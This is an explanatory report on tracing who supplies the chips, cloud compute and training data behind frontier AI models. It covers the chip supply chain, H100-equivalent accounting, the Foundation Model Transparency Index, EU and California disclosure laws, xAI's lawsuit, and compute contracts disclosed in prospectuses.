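# Tracing who supplied the compute, chips and data behind frontier AI models

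## The inputs to a training run and the companies that supply them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To train one, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind processes huge amounts of text and images on thousands of specialized chips, usually for weeks. Most of these inputs come from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), an update from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it. Both rent computing power from cloud providers, which bought their chips from other companies. The data also reaches developers through chains of suppliers, but there are many more suppliers and fewer records.

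The industry calls computing power "compute". The term can mean the number of operations in a training run or the capacity of a stock of chips.

### From chip design to rented compute

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that training requires. The leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, though AMD and Huawei also design them. Engineers use specialized software to turn a list of requirements into files that describe the chip's physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

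Nearly all the designers then send their files to the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. In the plant, machines shine light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon disk called a wafer. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the material under the coating, and the plant repeats this cycle for each layer, over hundreds of steps. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print these patterns.

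The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. An analyst quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) put SK Hynix first among them. The memory makers ship the memory to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a process called CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI counts advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, and TSMC controls most of the advanced wafers and essentially all of the CoWoS packaging.

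Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips in servers and racks. The three big Taiwanese ones are Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta, according to DIGITIMES's *Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta to sustain trillion-dollar revenue on AI server in 2026*. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of building 40% of the world's AI servers and was aiming for 45% as early as 2027, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026). The 40% figure is Foxconn's own. Assemblers make chips harder to trace because a chip designer often sells to the assembler and attributes the revenue to it, so the designer's sales records may not show which company ends up using the chips.

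The servers go into a data center, a building with the electricity and cooling to run them. A large site can cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a figure of $32 billion for Stargate Abilene, which serves OpenAI. Cloud providers own or lease such buildings and rent out the machines inside. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Oracle is another big supplier of AI compute, and newer companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialize in renting out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

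The reasons for this concentration vary from step to step. Fabrication works close to the scale of single atoms, and other companies have found it easier to hire TSMC than to reproduce its know-how. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from software. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements (2025), points to Nvidia's early start and to CUDA, the programming platform it bundles with its chips. CUDA has become the industry standard, so a customer who leaves Nvidia must also give up familiar tools. In cloud computing, the paper finds high fixed costs and fees that customers pay to move their data out.

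Size in one market also helps a company enter others. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The average large US company in its sample sold products in two of these layers in the early 2000s and in three to four by the early 2020s. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix, however, have stayed specialized.

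Estimates of Nvidia's share depend on what they count. Gambacorta and Shreeti put it above 90% of the market. IAPS gives 80 to 95% but leaves out TPUs because Google rented them out rather than selling them. Epoch AI includes TPUs and estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips shipped by late 2025 and just over 66% of the computing capacity. Epoch AI's count is the useful one for tracing because chips that were never sold can still train frontier models.

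### Where the data comes from

Anthropic published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 under the EU's AI Act. The summary covers nearly every kind of source in current use. It puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images.

Much of this material comes from the open web. Anthropic used Common Crawl, a public repository of copied web pages, and sent out its own crawler, ClaudeBot, between March 2024 and July 2026. The people who wrote those pages are suppliers too, though most never signed a contract and may not know they supplied anything.

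Other data comes from deals with suppliers. Anthropic confirms that it licensed datasets from rightsholders and obtained private datasets from third parties, but it names none of them. Some of its text comes from printed works it acquired. Developers also pay experts to write hard problems with solutions, and annotators to mark the better of two model answers. Anthropic lists such preference data among its training material but doesn't name who provided it. *An Evolving AI Supply Chain* (Mulani, 2025) describes a fast-growing market of companies that curate and process data for developers.

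Developers also get training data from their users. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user allows it or sends in feedback, and on its own employees' use of unreleased models. Companies with large consumer services have more user data. Gambacorta and Shreeti cite Google's data from Gmail, Meta's from Facebook and Microsoft's from LinkedIn, and expect this advantage to grow as fresh public data becomes scarce.

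The last source is synthetic data, which other AI models generate. The EU form has a field for the names of any models on the market that produced it. Anthropic listed types of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, and added that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Synthetic data makes a model's origins much harder to establish, because the books and web pages used to train an older model also influence a newer model trained on its output, even if the newer model's developer never held a copy of them.

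A chip is easier to trace than a text because it can be in only one place at a time and someone paid thousands of dollars for it. Anyone can copy a text and leave the original in place.

### Maker, owner, operator and user

Phrases like "Microsoft's chips" or "Nvidia's compute" can refer to a company in any of four roles. The maker designs the chip, and TSMC usually fabricates it. The owner holds title to the chip, the operator runs the data center where it sits, and the user trains or runs models on it.

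Tarn, an invented developer, rents chips from two invented cloud companies. Alder Cloud provides 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Birch Cloud provides 50,000 chips of its own design, each rated at 2.3 times the speed of an H100.

| Role | Chips at Alder | Chips at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Nvidia | Birch |
| Owner | A joint venture of Alder and outside investors | Birch |
| Operator | Alder | Birch |
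| User | Tarn | Tarn |

Google resembles Birch. It holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and its own TPUs make up around three quarters of that, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Some real data centers belong to joint ventures like Alder's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The chain can also be longer than Tarn's. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out again, and SpaceX, which has a frontier developer of its own, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

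Even a complete table would not show which chips trained a particular model. Suppose that Tarn trained its newest model only at Birch and used Alder's chips to answer customers' questions. A journalist who found the contract with Alder might wrongly report that Nvidia chips trained the model. A developer inside a large company may also have access to only part of that company's compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind cannot use all the compute Google owns, because Google rents out a large portion and assigns more to its other products.

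### The H100-equivalent

Tarn has 150,000 chips, but that number says little about its capacity, because the two kinds differ in speed. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e). The Nvidia H100 serves as the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit, each type of chip contributes:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

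"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation. Developers now widely use 8-bit formats for training and for inference (running a finished model). Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds for chips that lack an 8-bit mode. Tarn has 100,000 H100e at Alder and 50,000 × 2.3 = 115,000 at Birch, or 215,000 in total.

Counting chips without converting them to H100e can understate growth in computing capacity. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing capacity of those shipments doubled because the newer chips are faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts roughly 800,000 chips, equivalent to 2 million H100e.

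H100e measures the combined peak speed of a set of chips. Multiplying that speed by the length of a training run and by the share of peak speed the chips achieve gives the total number of operations in the run. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If Tarn ran all its Birch chips for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, the run would total about 6 × 10^26 operations.

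The unit is based on specifications and ignores memory, the links between chips and software quality. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the constraint. It works less well for inference, which depends more on memory. Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference in November 2026 and found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

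### Tracing, attribution and disclosure

Tracing means finding out where an input came from. Attribution means assigning an input, or the emissions it caused, to a particular company or model, and it always needs a rule. Disclosure means a company telling others what it knows.

How much compute a company is credited with can depend as much on the attribution rule as on the facts. Epoch AI's data on owners assigns rented compute to the cloud provider, so it would list 215,000 H100e under Tarn's cloud providers and none under Tarn. The data on users would list the same 215,000 under Tarn. Both entries would be correct, but adding them together would count every chip twice.

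Companies often disclose only part of what an outsider needs. Nvidia has said that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among named companies. Sometimes the developer discloses nothing. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, examined documents for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site in May 2026. Press reports had widely linked the Chinese developer DeepSeek to Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek's model documentation did not mention them.

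### Who wants to know

Export-control officials want to know where chips are, who uses them, and how exports affect manufacturing capacity. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a recent US policy on licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip requires evidence that exports to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

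Copyright holders care about the training data because an author who suspects that a developer copied their book needs evidence before claiming payment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on training summaries, one purpose of the EU's rules is to let rightsholders judge whether a developer met the legal conditions for mining their work.

Buyers of AI systems have legal duties they cannot meet without information from further up the supply chain, as Brown (2023) argued about the UK in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*. Buyers also have security reasons to find out who supplied the data. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, urges organizations to "know your supplier", because an attacker can plant harmful examples in a dataset, and a university that hosts a dataset may not know who uploaded it.

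An investor in Alder would want to know how much of its income depends on Tarn, and whether Tarn could leave for Birch. Climate accountants need to know where the data center is, which determines the source of its electricity, and who made the chip, because the manufacturers' emissions count toward the supply chain. Safety regulators need to know the size of the training run, because several governments impose duties for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If Tarn split one run between its two clouds, neither cloud provider could tell from its own records that the whole run had exceeded that amount.

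No single kind of evidence is enough to trace a model's inputs to their suppliers. A financial filing might show that Tarn paid Birch, and a satellite image might show the size of Birch's building, but an investigator would need other evidence to learn which model Tarn trained there.

| Evidence | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Developers' statements | Which suppliers and kinds of data does the developer acknowledge? |
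| Financial filings | Who paid whom, and how much? |
| Satellite images and permits | How big is a data center, and how much power can it draw? |
| Customs records | Which countries did the chips enter, and in what quantity? |
| Criminal cases | How did particular chips reach a forbidden buyer? |
| Checks on the chips themselves | Where is this chip, and what is it running? |
| Tests on finished models | Did this model learn from a given text or from another model? |
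| Signed records | What did a supplier or device vouch for, and has anyone altered the record? |

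## What developers disclose, voluntarily and by law

The simplest evidence about a developer's suppliers is what the developer publishes. Most of it is voluntary and appears in model cards (short documents that describe a released model), technical reports and answers to researchers' questions. EU law has required some disclosures since August 2025, and a California law has required others since January 2026.

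### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of these disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that other products can be built on, so the index covers smaller developers as well as frontier ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which scored 13 companies on the flagship models they offered in May 2025. That edition was still the latest in early December 2026.

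The index consists of 100 questions, called indicators, each worth one point: 34 concern the inputs to a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. A developer gets the point for compute provider if it says whose machines trained the model, and the point for hardware if it gives both the type and the number of chips. The data indicators cover the five largest sources of each kind of data: public datasets, licensed data, data from users, new data that people made for the purpose, and synthetic data. Others cover what the developer pays for licensed data, and what data workers earn, where they live and what labor protections they have.

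The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports about their own models: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team compiled reports for six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or didn't reply. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could object or add information before the scores became final, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

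A company gets a point for making a sufficiently specific statement. The scorers work from documents and don't inspect data centers or contracts. If Tarn reported that it trained its model at Birch, it would get the point for compute provider even if the training had happened at Alder.

A developer can also earn a point without making the figure public. A developer that rents its machines may not know how much electricity they used, but the team still gives it the energy point if it says so and names the company that has the information. This rule is useful for tracing because developers can earn the point by naming a supplier. A developer can usually also earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

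| Company | Customers | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Compute (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | 12 | 9 |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | 7 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | 11 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | Both | 41 | 4 | 1 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 | 4 | 2 |
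| Alibaba | Both | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Both | 14 | 0 | 1 |

### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the index team, presents the fall as a decline in transparency but notes that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter.

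The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time, with an average score of 21.5. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions lost an average of five or six points, about a third of the headline fall. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta lost 29, OpenAI lost 14, and the other four each lost fewer than ten.

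Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This lowers scores because companies often include previously unpublished facts in their own reports. For 59% of the indicators on inputs, only companies that had written their own reports scored.

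Some of the decline is real, however, and doesn't depend on how the team worded its questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10^23 operations, but in 2025 it gave neither figure for its newer model.

### Compute providers and hardware

Nine of the 13 companies disclosed their compute provider, the highest rate for any indicator on inputs. Seven said they used their own machines: Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI. Only AI21 Labs and Writer named outside companies, and between them they use Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Lambda Labs.

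The four companies that did not name a provider were Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the frontier developers that depend most on cloud companies.

Fewer companies described their chips. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek gave the type and number. AI21 Labs said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, though a year earlier it had given exact counts for each kind. Meta gave a total of 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100s for the Llama 4 models, but not the number of chips. The same total could come from 10,000 chips running for a month or 2,500 running for four months. A reader can estimate the amount of computation from it, but not the size of the cluster, which an investigator would need to match the training run to a building.

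Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used. Wan and colleagues point out that developers disclose least about the models that Epoch AI estimates required the most compute. Google said it withheld the figure because, combined with a model's parameter count and a summary of its data, it could help competitors or attackers work out how Google builds its models. Anthropic gave a more general reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying it was proprietary.

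Energy disclosures depend on the same information. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, emissions or water. Meta and IBM were the only large American technology companies to give an emissions figure. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of CO2 equivalent, before accounting for its purchases of clean electricity.

### Data sources and data workers

Companies scored 31% on average for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing its basic properties, such as its size and languages. Eight of the 13 got no points for properties. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, even though journalists had reported many licensing deals between developers and publishers. It was also the only one to describe its data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it, according to Stanford HAI, and the only one to give outsiders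 such as auditors access to the data.

Wan and colleagues attribute this secrecy partly to copyright lawsuits. A developer that names a source may give its owner evidence for a claim, and the sums can be large. Anthropic settled one such case with authors for $1.5 billion. But Wan and colleagues don't think lawsuits explain everything, since IBM faces the same law and scored full marks. They conclude that each company's own choices explain much of the difference.

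The index includes three questions about human work on data: who produced the data, what instructions they received and what conditions they worked under. IBM got the points for all three. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI got none, and OpenAI earned one point for data acquisition as a whole. In the 2024 edition, several companies answered the labor questions by stating that they used no human labor to create training data. Outsiders can't easily check that answer, because a developer can hire annotators through an agency that the model's documentation doesn't name.

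Developers can also get training data from other models. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed whether their flagship model depended on another model, for example as a "teacher" whose answers the new model learned to imitate. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not.

### Companies that sell to businesses

The companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored 68 on average, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. The gap is wider for inputs, where the business-focused companies scored about five times as many points as the others. Wan and colleagues suggest that customers create the gap, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's legal risk and wants to know where the data came from. IBM's advertising appeals to this worry by mentioning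 rivals whose models were trained on pirated data.

The sample includes only four business-focused companies, so the averages depend heavily on three of them, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Amazon scored 39 overall and three of the 21 points for data acquisition and compute. The other three build much smaller models than the frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7–8 million. Outsiders can therefore learn most from the index about models that use little of the world's compute, perhaps because these three companies have fewer secrets that a competitor would pay for.

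Releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) doesn't guarantee disclosure either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their weights, yet all three scored in the lower half. DeepSeek did better on compute than its total suggests, because it disclosed its provider, hardware, the length of the training run and how it divided compute among its teams.

### What model releases show

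The index covers 13 companies. Hugging Face examined far more models in its 2026 study, but looked only at the chips used for training. Its researchers built a program that searches each model's card, research paper and code repository, if they exist, for signs of a chip maker. These signs can be direct, such as "H100", or indirect, such as a reference to Nvidia's CUDA platform. Where the signs were weak, the researchers used a language model to decide.

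The program found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. It found no sign of any chipmaker for at least 40%, which leaves less than a fifth for Google, AMD, Huawei and the rest. The true rate of disclosure is probably lower, since a repository may mention CUDA only because the finished model runs on Nvidia chips, whatever chips trained it. A model card that mentions H100s doesn't show which cloud provider owned them.

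For proprietary models, whose weights the developer keeps private, the study relies on a database from Epoch AI, which lists the training hardware for 38% of them. Some of those entries come from outside reports rather than developers. Public sources link both OpenAI and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither company says which chips trained which model or in what proportions. Zhipu AI was the only notable Chinese developer whose own documentation mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Hugging Face's researchers add that some information exists only in Chinese-language announcements.

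Where an investigator looks can therefore change the result, and *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured by how much. It examined the evidence that 10 publishers gave for 26 code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including consent, licensing, wages and energy. For each document and aspect, a language model answered five increasingly demanding yes-or-no questions and had to supply a passage to support every "yes". A second step rejected some answers that the passages didn't support.

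The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when the program used only the model cards, and 2.82 when it also followed the cards' links to papers, dataset descriptions and other documents. For example, a tool that compiles inventories of a model's components found the technical paper for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but listed the energy use as missing. The paper reports that training the 7-billion-parameter version used 131 megawatt-hours, with emissions of about 52 tons.

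The wider search reversed the trend Xu and colleagues found when they compared newer releases with older ones. Among large changes in score, they counted 14 declines in disclosure and 7 improvements using model cards alone, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents. This matters for interpreting studies that report falling transparency, including the index, although its researchers do search beyond model cards. Following links can also introduce errors, because one paper may describe several models and a figure for one version can be attached to another.

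More searching found little additional information about workers. Even with every linked document included, wages, working conditions and legal employment scored no higher than 1.62 out of 5, and for each, more than half of the models had no evidence. As in the index, a high ES-Trace score reflects detailed disclosure, not good practice, so a publisher that described very low wages precisely would score well.

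### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and regulators have been able to impose penalties since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

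The Act requires developers to prepare one document for the public and another for officials. The public one summarizes the content used for training and follows a template from the EU's AI Office. A developer must name the large public datasets it used, the crawlers it ran and the web domains from which it copied the most material, whether or not the websites agreed. For licensed data, it only has to state that it signed licenses and for what type of content, so a news publisher with a confidential license can stay anonymous. If it obtained private datasets from other companies, it lists those that are already publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.

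The second document, the technical documentation, covers the number of operations in the training run, the training time, the known or estimated energy use, and where the data came from and how the developer selected it. The developer keeps this file and gives it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The Act doesn't require the file to name the cloud provider, though the AI Office may ask for further information when it checks compliance. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

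A voluntary code of practice, written by thirteen independent experts, sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. It includes a form that lists each item of technical documentation and marks which items go to the authorities and which to companies that build products on the model. The figures for training compute and energy go only to the authorities. Developers report training time partly in days of use for each type of chip, so officials may learn whose chips they used, but the form has no field for the cloud provider. A developer can leave out the energy figure if a compute or hardware supplier hasn't provided the information needed to estimate it.

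By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the documentation duties. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed, but the Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

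Wan and colleagues doubt that the Act will make developers much more open to the public, because most of the information it requires goes to officials. The code of practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of their documentation. Training data is the exception, and they expect the public summaries to raise scores in future editions of the index, whose data indicators they aligned with the EU template. They disclose that Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the code.

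### Three descriptions of training data compared

The first summaries make it possible to test that expectation. The table below compares three descriptions of training data. Two come from the 2025 index. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google's answer for Gemini 2.5, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* uses a passage Anthropic published about Claude 4. The third is Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5.

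| | Google on Gemini 2.5 | Anthropic on Claude 4 | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for publishing | Voluntary | Voluntary | EU law |
| Amount of data | Not given | Not given | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images |
| Web pages | "Publicly-available web-documents" | Public information up to March 2025, partly from its own crawler | Common Crawl, and its own crawler from March 2024 to July 2026 |
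| Data from other companies | Not mentioned | Non-public data from third parties | Licensed datasets from rightsholders, and private datasets from third parties |
| Paid human work | Preference data, with no source | Data-labeling services and paid contractors | Preference data, with no source |
| Data from users | Not mentioned | From users who opted in | From users who allow it or send feedback, and from employees |
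| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Data generated inside Anthropic | Types of model used, including unreleased Anthropic models |
| Licensors and data vendors named | None | None | None |

Google mostly described the content of its data: text, code, images, audio and video. It said it used "most" of the industry's methods for acquiring data but did not specify which, and the index team gave it no point. Anthropic listed kinds of supplier in its passage on Claude 4, and the team gave it the point. Anthropic disclosed that it buys data and pays contractors, but did not name the suppliers or give amounts.

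The EU summary adds facts that website owners and authors can use. A website owner can search the site's access logs for visits by Anthropic's crawler between the two dates, and an author can check whether Common Crawl contains a particular page. These checks narrow the question to a known period or dataset, but neither proves that Anthropic trained on the page, because developers filter what they collect.

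The two Anthropic documents reveal almost equally little about the companies that sold it data, though the law requires only one of them. The EU summary separates rightsholders from other third parties, and the older passage mentions labeling services, which the EU summary doesn't identify as a source. The template allows licensors and data vendors to stay anonymous, so better compliance won't reveal them.

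### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use and that were released or substantially changed since January 2022. Developers of these systems must post a description of their training data on their own websites. The law calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a court's account quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

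On paper, AB 2013 goes further toward naming suppliers than the EU template does. It requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of their datasets and whether they bought or licensed them. But it doesn't specify whether a phrase such as "commercial data vendors" would be sufficient. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law also doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. An illustrator might learn a dataset's name and when the data was collected, but would then have to search the dataset for their drawing. The law doesn't require any disclosure about compute or chips.

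| Document | Who can read it | What it contains | Must it name suppliers? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | Kinds and approximate amounts of data | Large public datasets and the main web domains, but not licensors | Fines since August 2, 2026 |
| EU technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Operations, training time, energy, origin of data | No requirement to name the cloud provider | Fines since August 2, 2026 |
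| Code of practice form | The same authorities, and in part companies that build on the model | The same items, with set units | Type of chip, but not the cloud provider | Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are not |
| AB 2013 documentation | Everyone | High-level summary on twelve topics | "Sources or owners" of datasets, with no set level of detail | In force since January 1, 2026, with no penalty clause of its own |

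### xAI's lawsuit against California

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. xAI first argues that developers spend heavily to find good data and that their datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It says that forcing a company to publish such a secret permanently destroys the secret's value, and so takes property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

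xAI's argument for secrecy is strongest where it concerns suppliers. A rival that learned which little-known archive had improved Grok could immediately license it too. The argument is weaker against AB 2013's requirement for a summary. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the law doesn't require developers to hand over the data itself. Whitmer and Rashkovich support California and compare the law to an ingredient label on food. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that much of what xAI claims as its own secret is personal information and copyrighted work obtained from other people.

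xAI also relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. US courts give the government more freedom when it requires sellers to state facts about their products. California says that this is such a case. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta argued that the information helps consumers choose between AI models and called it "classic commercial speech". xAI had told the trial court that consumers don't care about training data. If that were true, the law would be harder to defend as consumer protection, though publishers and artists would still have a use for the information.

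The company's third claim is that the law is too vague for developers to know what they must disclose. This is in tension with the trade-secret claim, because if a general answer might satisfy the law, a developer may be able to comply without revealing much. The company's competitors Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have done so. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit* reports that both are complying, though it is an announcement by a news organization that has filed a brief on California's side and is suing OpenAI over copyright.

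On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The ruling was preliminary and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a filing quoted in Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

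The appeals court heard the case on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and brought up recent decisions in which the Ninth Circuit upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, so Bernal's ruling stands and California can enforce the law. xAI is asking only that the state not enforce the law against xAI while the case continues, so a win on this appeal would leave other developers' duties in place for now.

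## Estimating each developer's compute from filings, permits and satellite images

Neither California's law nor the EU's public summary covers compute, but investors want to know how much a company has promised to pay and to whom. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1, describing its finances, main contracts and risks. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI (now called SpaceXAI), filed one in May 2026, and Anthropic filed one in October. OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft, so outsiders know much less about its contracts.

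### Suppliers in the prospectuses

SpaceX described its terms for renting Anthropic capacity at two data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, in a passage of its prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). SpaceX would earn nearly $45 billion over the full term, but the notice period guaranteed it only about $3.75 billion.

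Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on October 26. Anthropic had not named a compute provider in the 2025 transparency index, but the prospectus names at least eight suppliers of chips or cloud capacity, listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The table below follows that list, with a newer figure for Google from the November 2 amendment, reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

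| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | 2026–2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
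| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110.0 billion | 2026–2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | On breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | On breach or missed targets |
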